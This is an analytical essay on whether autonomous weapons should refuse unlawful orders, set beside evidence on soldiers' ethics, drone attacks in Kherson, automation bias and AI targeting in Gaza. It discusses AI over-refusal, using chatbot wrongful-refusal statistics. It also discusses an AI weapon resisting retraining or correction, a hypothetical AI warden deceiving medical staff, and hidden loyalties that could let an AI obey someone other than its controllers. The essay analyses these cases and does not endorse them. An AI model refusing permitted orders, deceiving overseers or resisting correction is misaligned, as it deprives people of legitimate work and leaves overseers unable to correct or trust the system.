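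The soldier comparison tells us little about military systems, however. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A model built for the armed forces might follow different rules. (Suppliers can also set limits by contract, which is a separate matter from how they train a model.)

### The children in the house

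*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), an early report to the US Navy, lists "refusing an otherwise-legitimate order" among the worries about such machines. In its example, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding, and the robot refuses because its sensors can see through the walls and detect children inside.

The order was not manifestly unlawful when the commander gave it, because he did not know about the children. Even with children inside, the attack may be lawful, but he has to call it off if the harm to them would be excessive. The robot should therefore begin by holding fire and telling him what it has detected. What ought to happen next depends on his reply:

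| The commander's reply | What he and the machine disagree about | Should the refusal stand? |
|---|---|---|
| He had no idea, and he cancels the attack | Nothing | The question no longer arises |
| A scout saw the family leave, so the sensors must be wrong | A fact | Yes, until somebody checks |
| The children are there, but the men are about to shell a crowded village | How much harm would be excessive | Unclear |
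| The children's deaths do not matter | Whether to protect civilians at all | Yes |

The first reply is probably the most common, and it doesn't require a clash of values. A machine that could only pause and report would save the children in that case.

The fourth position is mainly about the commander who doesn't care and is unlikely to admit it. He will tell the robot that the family has left or that the village is in danger, and the robot has no reliable way to distinguish him from an honest officer who says the same thing. Asking for a reason still does some good, because he has to put a claim on record that somebody else can check, and a few officers who would give a brutal order would hesitate to lie to support it.

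A weapon that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would have to fire once it had a plausible reason. A weapon that refused whenever it detected children would stop the brutal officer, but it would also leave the village undefended. Insurgents who learned of the rule would have reason to keep children nearby.

### Wrongful refusals

Suppose the small figures in the house are adults crouching behind the furniture and firing on a patrol in the street. The robot still refuses to attack, and two soldiers die. Their families will ask why a machine could overrule the officer who was trying to save the soldiers.

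Little is known about how often this would happen, though AI companies publish figures on how often chatbots refuse requests. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Depending on the test, it refused between 85% and 99% of requests that broke the rules and between 15% and 29% of acceptable ones.

These tests measured whether a chatbot would write something, and newer models have replaced GPT-4.5. No comparable figures appear to be public for weapons that receive unlawful orders. The numbers are still useful for showing why wrongful refusals are such a serious problem. Let *p* be the share of orders that are unlawful, *r* the share of unlawful orders that the machine refuses, and *w* the share of lawful orders that it wrongly refuses. Then:

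share of refusals that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If 10 of every 1,000 orders in an army were unlawful, a weapon with the chatbot's error rates would refuse 9 or 10 of them, along with roughly 150 to 290 of the 990 lawful orders. Only 3% to 6% of its refusals would be correct. Officers would soon assume that a refusal was a mistake and press for an override.

For half of its refusals to be correct, the weapon could wrongly refuse only about 1% of lawful orders, or about 0.1% if only one order in a thousand were unlawful.

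The calculation probably overstates the problem of wrongful refusals. Testers often choose harmless requests that look harmful, so a weapon might make fewer errors with ordinary orders. Limiting refusals to manifestly unlawful orders should also reduce errors greatly, because few lawful orders look like an order to shoot prisoners. Soldiers can often withdraw or use another weapon after a wrongful refusal, but nobody can reverse a massacre, so a society might reasonably accept several wrongful refusals to prevent one massacre.

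This last argument is weaker if autonomous weapons have replaced most other weapons. A patrol with its own rifles can survive a robot's mistake, but an army of identical robots would make the same mistake everywhere at once, and an enemy who discovered what triggered it could disarm them all.

### A machine that nobody can punish

A soldier who obeys an order they had a duty to refuse can be court-martialed. It seems odd to say that a weapon has the same duty if it can't be punished for failing to refuse.

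O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the law can impose duties on an entity, which they call a "legal actor", without treating it as a person or giving it rights. Punishment is one way to make people obey, but engineers can shape a machine's behaviour directly, and a government can decline to use a machine that fails the test. MacIntosh would hold a machine's makers and users accountable, rather than the machine itself, until the machine could really choose its own goals, justify its choices and learn from its moral mistakes.

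When design fails to prevent harm, the victims still need a remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine out of spite, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if the warden is an AI agent that deceived the medical staff, and the state has immunity, there may be nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people harmed by the federal government's AI henchmen sue the government directly. Foreign villagers harmed by autonomous weapons would need something similar, but they have less influence over Congress than American prisoners do.

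A machine's immunity to punishment also removes an obstacle to refusing criminal orders. A private who doubts an order has to weigh the risk of a court martial, his pay and his friends' opinion of him, usually within seconds. A weapon has no career or family to threaten, so if engineers can make it recognise a criminal order, fear will not prevent it from refusing.

### Power for whoever trained it

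If nobody in the chain of command can override a weapon's refusal, the people who decided what it would refuse have a lot of power, and they may be a few dozen employees of one company. Davidson and colleagues fear hidden loyalties, which would be most useful in such a weapon because it could refuse the president's orders on respectable legal grounds while obeying somebody else.

Coup plotters would notice that power had shifted to whoever controls the AI. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about the effects of Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that they would pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI. An owner who controls the software may also be able to remove the refusals.

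Following the law instead of the company's values limits the trainers' power, but somebody still has to interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this as an open problem and consider several candidates:

- The machine could use its own judgement. It might then reach a legal conclusion that no court would accept, and act on it.

- It could predict what a court would decide. This ties it to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. A prediction would also have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge.

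- It could follow the president's lawyers, who already interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law that let machines reject the president's interpretation would intrude on his authority.

An autonomous weapon built to follow the administration's lawyers would have carried out the boat strikes, while one built to follow the critics' view of the law would have refused. That refusal would have meant software overruling an elected government on whether the country was in an armed conflict. Even people who think the strikes were illegal might hesitate to give a machine that power.

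If every weapon followed the latest court ruling, a single district judge could change the behaviour of a whole army. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges from around the country should hear such cases first. That would make it harder to seek out a sympathetic judge, but a panel takes time to assemble, and a weapon may have to decide within minutes.

The practical way to reduce the trainers' power is to keep the list of refusals short. Killing a domestic political opponent, shooting prisoners and firing on a peaceful crowd are crimes under almost any interpretation of the law, so it matters less who interprets it. It would still matter sometimes, as the dispute over the second strike on the shipwrecked men shows.

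### Refusing an order and accepting correction

Many AI safety researchers want people to be able to correct, retrain and switch off any advanced system. They fear that a system with a mistaken goal might deceive its developers or resist attempts to stop it. From the outside, a weapon that its controllers cannot overrule looks much like the system they fear.

A machine can refuse an order without resisting its controllers in other ways, just as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without turning his rifle on his officer. Claude's constitution allows the model to object and refuse, like a conscientious objector, but not to lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid being shut down or retrained. A weapon built this way would not fire when ordered to commit a massacre, but anyone with the authority to switch it off could still do so.

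The weapon's refusal stops the minister only for that afternoon. He can have the weapon switched off, order the engineers to train the refusal out of it, and send it back a month later. If the weapon accepts the retraining, he has overridden its refusal. If it resists, nobody can correct it when it is wrong, and the patrol outside the house will keep losing soldiers to the same mistake.

A possible compromise is to let any operator stop the weapon at once, but require several institutions to approve any change to what it refuses to do. These institutions, such as the ministry, a court and a legislative committee, would not answer to the same person. After a change, the weapon would have to pass the law-following test again before returning to service. People could still correct the weapon, but no single controller could remove its refusals.

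This arrangement delays corrections even when they are urgent. A ministry that has just lost a patrol because a weapon wrongly refused an order will not want to wait for a committee, and in wartime it will probably ask for an exemption. The arrangement also needs a court and a legislature that can still say no to the minister, and engineers who will not secretly make the change for him.

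## Whether soldiers and drone operators hold the constraints themselves

Each of the four positions depends on a guess about how soldiers behave. Arkin expects them to break the law of war when they are angry or frightened, while defenders of the chain of command expect most soldiers to obey that law. Supporters of a ban and supporters of machines that refuse orders both assume that human soldiers hold fire often enough that replacing them would matter.

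### What US troops in Iraq said about civilians

Arkin's evidence about anger came from a survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006. The Army had sent teams to study the troops' mental health before, but Mental Health Advisory Team IV was the first to ask about ethics, at the request of commanders in Iraq. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, listed some of the answers:

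| Statement, in short | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to get information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
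| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

The 53% of soldiers in the first row who did not agree probably include some with no opinion, because troops answered on a five-point scale. The 17% who would treat every non-combatant as an insurgent are harder to excuse, because they reject the distinction between fighters and civilians.

Sources also disagree about the last row, where a later Army study gives 44% of soldiers instead of 55%. The lower figure may come from a total that includes soldiers who left the question blank, but about a fifth of soldiers would have had to skip it. On either figure, a civilian's family could not count on a military witness to come forward.

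The troops described their conduct as better than these opinions suggest. About 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property. Some surely lied or forgot, but many who would not endorse "dignity and respect" probably never hit anyone. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report having mistreated non-combatants as those with low levels. Harben gives the same ratio for troops who had seen heavy combat and for those with signs of a mental health problem.

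According to HuffPost, officials chose the units that had seen the most combat. The results may therefore describe the soldiers who matter most here, since those in heavy fighting have the most opportunity to harm civilians, but they do not describe the Army as a whole.

The Army asked soldiers again in 2007, when Mental Health Advisory Team V (2008) surveyed 2,195 of them and adjusted the results for sex, rank and time in Iraq. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily rose from 11% to 14%, and the share who reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant rose from 5% to 6%. Both changes could be due to chance. The only clear improvement was that fewer soldiers said members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, down from 10% to 7%.

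By then, the share of soldiers who had come under attack or ambush had fallen from 66% to 52%, again after adjustment. If combat were the only cause of mistreatment, mistreatment should have fallen too.

Congress asked what the military planned to do about the 2006 results. The Department of Defense argued in its reply, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), that nobody had shown that mental health problems cause soldiers to mistreat civilians. Soldiers might instead feel guilty or depressed later about something they did in combat. This is a fair point, and Arkin's argument has a similar weakness. Removing anger from the decision to fire prevents violations only if anger causes them, and a survey that measures both at the same time cannot establish that.

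### What US troops said about unlawful orders in 2025

In June 2025, political scientist Charli Carpenter's Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops about orders they would disobey. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them.

Carpenter and her doctoral student Geraldine Santoso report in an article carried by Asia Times (2025) that just over 40% of the troops gave a specific example of an order they would feel compelled to disobey. Harming civilians was the most common example, at 26%, and another 15% gave examples such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops. The researchers had not suggested any examples, so the percentages probably understate how many troops would object to each kind of order if asked about it directly.

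The most common answer does not quite match the law, because proportionality permits some attacks that harm civilians. A soldier who refused any order that would harm civilians would refuse some lawful strikes. A soldier who had learned that civilian deaths are sometimes lawful would need a more precise test to recognise a criminal order. O'Keefe and colleagues' law-following machine would face the same difficulty.

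More troops mentioned international law than US law when they explained how they would recognise an illegal order, according to Good Good Good's *4 out of 5 US troops surveyed understand their duty to disobey*, a repost of the researchers' article. Some expected President Trump to issue illegal orders and to change US law to permit them. This is a problem for the chain of command, which relies on the executive's lawyers to settle what is lawful, because at least some of the troops at the bottom do not intend to accept the lawyers' answer.

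If the 818 troops were a random sample, the margin of error on the 80% would be about 3 percentage points. A larger problem is that troops who worry about unlawful orders may be more willing to answer a survey about them. The survey also predates the boat strikes and the government's attempt to punish Senator Kelly for the video on illegal orders. Troops may have become more alert to unlawful orders since then, or more afraid to refuse them.

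The survey does not contradict the results from Iraq. A soldier who would defy a superior by refusing an order might still be unwilling to get a friend into trouble by reporting a killing. The troops in Iraq were also in the middle of a war.

In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls whether soldiers would actually disobey unlawful orders "a murkier question", and she does not claim that 80% would refuse.

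### Ninety minutes of ethics training

An army might be able to teach the constraints to soldiers who do not already hold them. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011) describes an attempt to do this with a US infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. The researchers say they knew of no other systematic assessment of such a programme.

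The general in charge of the division ordered the training because the 2007 survey showed no improvement in soldiers' conduct. Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, until the whole brigade had taken part. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The leader showed clips from war films and discussed them with a small group, following a script. One clip, from *Platoon*, showed American soldiers searching a village after a battle and becoming enraged at the villagers.

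The researchers compared two anonymous surveys in which soldiers described their own conduct over about three months. The "before" group was 397 soldiers from the brigade who had answered the Army's 2007 survey three to four months into a 15-month deployment. For the "after" group, the researchers picked 500 soldiers at random three to four months after the training, and 421 agreed to take part.

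| What soldiers reported | Before | After | Could the change easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | No |
| Damaged property when it was not necessary | 13.6% | 5.0% | No |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 6.1% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | No |
| Had comrades who ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | Yes |
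| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% | No |
| Thought torture acceptable to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | No |

These are large changes for so little teaching. But a before-and-after comparison measures everything that changed between the two dates, not just the training. Researchers can separate the two if they have a similar group that received no training:

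effect of training = (after − before, trained soldiers) − (after − before, untrained soldiers)

In the trained brigade, the share of soldiers who damaged property fell by 8.6 percentage points. Warner and colleagues had no untrained brigade for comparison, because the general had ordered the training for the whole division. If the share in an untrained brigade had fallen by 6 points over the same months, the training would account for only 2.6 points of the drop.

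They argue that conduct would probably have got worse without the training, because in the 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the war having stayed about the same, and violence in Iraq fell sharply between the summer of 2007 and the spring of 2008.

In the study's own figures, 50% of the soldiers surveyed before the training had come under attack or ambush at some point in the deployment. The group surveyed afterward had been in Iraq about three times as long, yet the figure was only 51%. Much of the fighting may have come early, and the three months covered by the second survey may have been quieter. Since soldiers who had seen more combat reported more mistreatment, a quieter period could explain part of the improvement.

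The soldiers may also have learned which answers to give, since their leaders had explained their expectations and shown them results from the earlier surveys. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping the survey anonymous and waiting three months, but they did not check the answers against other evidence, such as complaints from Iraqis. They also did not ask soldiers whether they had unlawfully killed a civilian, which is more relevant to weapons than whether they had damaged property.

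Warner and colleagues found that combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. They gave each soldier a combat score from 0 to 45, and each additional point raised the odds of mistreating a non-combatant by about 7%, so ten additional points would roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress made no difference once they took combat into account. Only 28 soldiers in the later group admitted to mistreatment, so these estimates are rough.

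The study gives some support to Arkin, because the soldiers most exposed to combat behaved worst. It also supports relying on the chain of command, because soldiers seem to have responded when their leaders took the subject seriously. But if soldiers do what their leaders expect, they will probably also be brutal when their leaders expect brutality.

It is less clear whether training should aim at belief or obedience, and studies by the International Committee of the Red Cross differ on this. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), based partly on interviews with fighters in several countries, emphasized clear orders and real punishment. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), which included research on the Australian and Philippine armies, concluded that restraint lasts longer when soldiers adopt the values behind the law as their own. The later view matters more for autonomous weapons,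 because a planner who changes a setting in an office has no superior watching.

### Drone operators in Kherson

A human operator who can see the target ought to be a safeguard against killing civilians. The war in Ukraine tests this idea. Since July 2024, Russian forces have used small drones to attack people in the Ukrainian-controlled part of Kherson province, across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. The pilots steer by live video from the drones and can often see who is below.

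*They are hunting us*, a May 2025 report by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concludes that Russian forces committed murder as a crime against humanity and that the main purpose of their attacks was to spread terror among civilians. The Kyiv Independent reports that the Commission interviewed 91 people, among them survivors and local officials, and also drew on upwards of 300 videos and 600 posts on Telegram. The attacks killed roughly 150 civilians in about a year, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*.

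One attack is especially hard to explain as a mistake. In November 2024, an ambulance went to treat two civilians injured by a drone in the village of Stanislav. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports that another Russian drone then struck the ambulance.

By October 2025 the Commission had traced such attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river bank, up from about 100 in its earlier report. It also concluded that the attacks amounted to forcible transfer of the population because people had to leave their homes, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025).

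Russia denies deliberately attacking civilians in Ukraine and accuses Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in Russian-occupied territory. It has not cooperated with the Commission, which therefore had to infer the policy behind the attacks largely from the attacks themselves. The Commission argues that they followed a regular pattern and must therefore have been planned and directed (press release reproduced in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces' drone attacks against civilians*, 2025). Hundreds of similar attacks over many months are good evidence that commanders at least tolerated them, but weaker evidence of what each pilot was ordered to do.

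If the Commission is right, seeing a civilian does not reliably stop a drone operator from killing him. Nobody knows how often it does stop an operator, because investigators can count attacks but not the times an operator turned the drone away. Some operators may have regularly spared people.

The drone attacks in Kherson also weaken Arkin's argument that a robot can take more care because it has no life to lose. The pilots were kilometres away from the people they attacked, who could not hurt them. They could safely wait and look again, but being safe did not make them want to be careful.

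Built-in constraints would probably not have saved the people of Kherson either, since the state that wanted the attacks would also have controlled the settings. Supporters of a ban can still argue that a human pilot might testify against the commander who sent him.

### Troops who would not fire on a crowd, and troops who did

The case for keeping soldiers is strongest when a government orders them to shoot its own citizens. In Beijing in 1989, some soldiers refused orders and others obeyed. When the Chinese government declared martial law in May, crowds surrounded the army's trucks on the edge of the city and argued with the soldiers, and the troops withdrew. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, and a military court sent him to prison for five years.

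On the night of 3 June the army returned and shot its way towards Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Troops of the 38th Group Army, now under another commander, were among those who fired.

Xu seems to have held the constraint firmly, but his refusal made little difference to the people in the streets because the government could replace him. A general's refusal stops an order only if his successor also refuses or the soldiers disobey the successor. The government also brought in units from other parts of the country, whose soldiers were less likely to know anyone in the crowd.

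In the Philippines in 1986, enough troops refused to use force that President Ferdinand Marcos lost power. He sent marines with armoured vehicles against a rebel camp in Manila, but civilians blocked the road and the marines did not fire on them. Helicopter crews he expected to attack the camp landed there instead and joined the rebels, and he fled within days.

A country's forces can also behave differently from one crisis to the next. In January 2011 the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against protesters demanding President Hosni Mubarak's resignation. In August 2013 the security forces cleared a protest camp of Muslim Brotherhood supporters at Rabaa square in Cairo, killing at least 817 people by Human Rights Watch's count. The police led that operation with the army's support, so the two events did not involve quite the same people. Still, it is hard to believe that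 Egyptians in uniform had changed their views about shooting civilians in two and a half years, rather than their views about whose side the civilians were on.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security forces defected, by which Chenoweth and Stephan mean large-scale failures to carry out orders, not scattered desertions. Large non-violent campaigns were the most likely to cause such defections, partly because more soldiers had friends or relatives taking part.

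These findings do not prove that defections cause campaigns to succeed. Some soldiers defect because they can see that the government is about to fall and they want to be on the winning side. In that case the campaign would have succeeded anyway, and the defection would be weak evidence of the soldiers' morals.

But if a ruler orders a massacre, an officer who refuses because he expects to stand trial under the next government protects the crowd as well as one who refuses out of conscience.

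### Why soldiers may do what they say they would refuse

People are poor at predicting how they will behave under orders. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers at Yale University to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Psychiatrists he consulted expected about one volunteer in a thousand to continue to the highest voltage, but 26 out of 40 did in one well-known version of the experiment.

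Critics have argued that many of the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suspected the shocks were fake, which would make their obedience less alarming. The experiments also differ from military service, where a person who refuses an order may go to prison.

In one of the more encouraging versions of Milgram's experiment, two other participants, who were secretly working for him, refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 volunteers continued to the end. If soldiers behave the same way, one open refusal may lead to others, and an army will be safer when its soldiers can see what their comrades do. Drone pilots who work alone or in pairs may not know that anyone else has refused.

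A survey also removes much of the difficulty of a real order. Respondents know that the question is about unlawful orders, whereas a commander is unlikely to describe his order that way. A soldier has to get through several steps before he refuses:

share who refuse = share who know the duty × share of those who recognise the order as criminal × share of those who then act

Suppose that 80% of soldiers know they have a duty to refuse criminal orders, as in the 2025 survey. Suppose also that 60% of those soldiers recognise a particular order as criminal, and that 40% of those who recognise it refuse. These last two figures are invented for illustration. About 19% of all soldiers would then refuse the order. Teaching soldiers about their duty could raise that figure to 24% at most, because it would not change the other two rates.

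The people who control the order can influence both of those steps, by hiding the crime in a target list so that it is harder to recognise and by punishing the first person who refuses. Carpenter and Santoso say in an earlier version of their article, Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, that troops lack training in legal nuances and that the military conditions them to obey.

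Soldiers can also behave better than their attitudes suggest, as in Iraq, where troops expressed worse opinions about civilians than their reported behaviour reflected. Mental Health Advisory Team V concentrated on behaviour because earlier research had found only a weak link between attitudes and behaviour. An army can therefore get decent conduct from soldiers who do not believe in the rules, at least while the people enforcing those rules want decent conduct.

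### Whom to trust, and under what conditions

The evidence justifies moderate trust in ordinary soldiers whose commanders want them to obey the law. Most troops surveyed in Iraq reported no physical mistreatment of civilians, even in a brutal war, and their conduct may have improved when their leaders insisted on good conduct. Soldiers who have just been in heavy fighting deserve less trust, and Arkin's constraints would be most useful for them.

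When a government wants civilians dead, nobody should rely on a single operator to prevent the killing. The best hope is that the order needs many people's cooperation, and that some of them know the victims, can see one another refuse, and expect an independent court to side with them later.

Much less is known about the values of the engineers who write an autonomous weapon's rules, the planners who set its thresholds and the ministers who order it, though their values would matter more than the soldiers'. The surveys covered people in uniform, most of them of fairly low rank in the studies from Iraq, and there seems to be no comparable survey of these other groups.

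Better studies would not be especially hard to design. An army could give ethics training to some companies, chosen at random, months before others, and use the later companies as the untrained comparison group that Warner and colleagues lacked. It could also include unlawful orders in exercises, without warning, and count how many operators and planners refused. This would need care, because soldiers who expected fake orders might treat real ones as tests.

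The evidence from Kherson lacks a count of how often drone pilots see civilians and hold fire. Independent reviewers could estimate this from video of a random sample of flights, including those that ended without an attack. They could then run a governor's software on the same video and compare its mistakes with the pilots'. Militaries already record much of this footage, but they would have to let outsiders watch it.

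## Whether human approval works as a moral check on machine targeting

Militaries that use targeting support systems say a person approves every strike. This protects civilians only if that person wants to spare them and refuses when the software proposes a bad target. He may not refuse if he has only seconds to look, trusts the software more than his own judgement, or has orders that allow the strike even though he can see who else will die. Better training might correct misplaced trust in the software, but it would not change an order that permits twenty civilian deaths.

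### When the machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured this bias using a simulated drone war.

Each volunteer saw eight grey images of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol marked each image as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its own opinion, which agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. There were twelve rounds, and the volunteers never learned which answers were right.

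| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online volunteers would have done better by tossing a coin whenever the robot disagreed with them. They had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and they deferred to the robot less often when they had first identified the target as civilian, so they seem to have cared about sparing civilians. They shared that constraint but deferred to the robot on whether a target was civilian.

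The volunteers had some reason to defer to the robot. On average they were about 55% confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They also had little chance to discover that it was guessing. It disagreed with them in six of the twelve rounds, and a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory volunteer in about four. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but not how often.

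Analysts in a real war are often in the same position, because they may never find out which of the dead were fighters. But remembering a symbol is not much like studying drone footage, and none of the volunteers were recruited as soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues want researchers to repeat the work with military and police personnel on realistic tasks.

How much damage deference does depends on whether the person or the machine is more often right. Let *a* be the person's accuracy when working alone, *m* the machine's accuracy, and *s* the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. If *s* is the same whoever is right, then:

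accuracy after hearing the machine = *a* − *s*(*a* − *m*)

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives figures from 2024 for Maven, the US military's targeting support system, which was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The table below combines these figures with a hypothetical machine that is right 95% of the time.

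| Share of disagreements in which the analyst gives way | Accuracy with a 60% machine | Accuracy with a 95% machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 70% | 91% |
| 100% | 60% | 95% |

An analyst who always gives way adds nothing to either machine. With the poor machine, he also throws away the skill that was supposed to make him a safeguard. (A single accuracy figure treats killing a civilian and missing a fighter as equally bad, which the law of war does not.)

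### Who defers most

Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study of the problem, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

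People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when the adviser was an algorithm. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more deferential to algorithms.

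Participants also deferred more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had supposedly received "extensive testing and training". A commander could create both conditions by allowing less time for each decision and praising the software.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Holbrook's, because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. They also measure reliance, which is a bias only when excessive. Half the advice was correct, and someone who accepted correct advice after getting the answer wrong was behaving sensibly.

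The study's larger weakness is its participants' lack of skill. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five (53%), and guessing would have given 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this job, but trained personnel would surely score higher, and participants in the study who did better in practice deferred less.

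### The feeling of having done it

An analyst in a targeting cell is also following orders, which may weaken his sense that the result is his doing. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar and colleagues (2020) tested this with soldiers. Participants could give another person a painful electric shock for a little money. In some rounds they chose freely, and in others the experimenter told them what to do. After pressing a key, they estimated the delay before its effect. People tend to judge this delay as shorter when they feel they caused the effect, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

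Civilians gave longer estimates under orders than when they chose freely. Junior officer cadets gave long estimates in both conditions, as if they felt less responsible even for their own free choices. The rank or status of the person giving the orders made no difference, as *Only giving orders?*, an earlier experiment on commands, had also found. Trained officers had a stronger sense of agency.

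The researchers compared different people at different stages instead of following the same cadets through their careers, so they cannot tell whether officer training restored what early military life took away. The officers may have been different from the start, or the less responsible cadets may have left. However, civilians who thought they would suit military life did not resemble the cadets, which suggests that the environment had an effect.

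This experiment did not involve advice from a machine, and judging a time interval is very different from approving an air strike. The results still give a modest reason to assign approvals to experienced officers, and to doubt that a junior analyst will treat his hundredth approval of the day as his own decision to kill.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, described how Israel used AI to choose targets after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a program called Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, according to the article, the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

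Another system, Habsora or "the Gospel", proposed buildings to bomb. The Conversation relays an earlier report that Habsora produced targets "almost automatically". A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a targeted man came home, often to his family.

The investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), said that an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, just long enough to check that the person was male. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone.

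The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the people marked were not militants. According to Abraham, some had the same name as a militant or were using a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking the target's sex cannot catch these errors when the wrong person is a man. Spending an hour on the same check would have helped little more, so the instructions for the review mattered as much as its length.

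The army disputes much of this. It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary (2024), the army's position is that the software's output was only advisory.

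If officers nearly always accept the names on a list, the list effectively determines who is killed, even if the rules call it advisory. The best evidence would be the army's records of how long each check took and how many names officers rejected, but the army has not published them. Until it does, the claim that reviews took 20 seconds rests on anonymous officers, though they had first-hand knowledge and little to gain by saying they approved names almost automatically.

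### Who decided how many civilians could die

Abraham's sources also said that in those first weeks the army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked. Before the war, they said, it had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. They said the army had also authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians for a senior commander on several occasions.

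The limits on collateral damage were a policy, like the table in Arkin's prototype, rather than an output of Lavender. Commanders could have kept the old limit of zero while using the same software. People also decided the rating at which the army treated a man as a target, and a lower threshold meant more targets.

The number of bystander deaths permitted may well have mattered more than the software's mistakes. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 marked men at home, 100 of them marked by mistake, and each strike also kills one bystander on average, far below the reported limit. A perfect list would save those 100 men and the bystanders killed with them, but about 900 bystanders would still die in the strikes on real militants.

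Even with a whole afternoon to consider each strike and no machine to defer to, an officer could have approved these attacks without breaking his orders. Some officers might still have refused because they thought killing one junior fighter didn't justify killing 15 neighbours. Excessive harm is unlawful even if an order permits it, but an officer given a number by headquarters will probably assume that someone has already judged whether the harm is excessive.

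### The campaign against Iran

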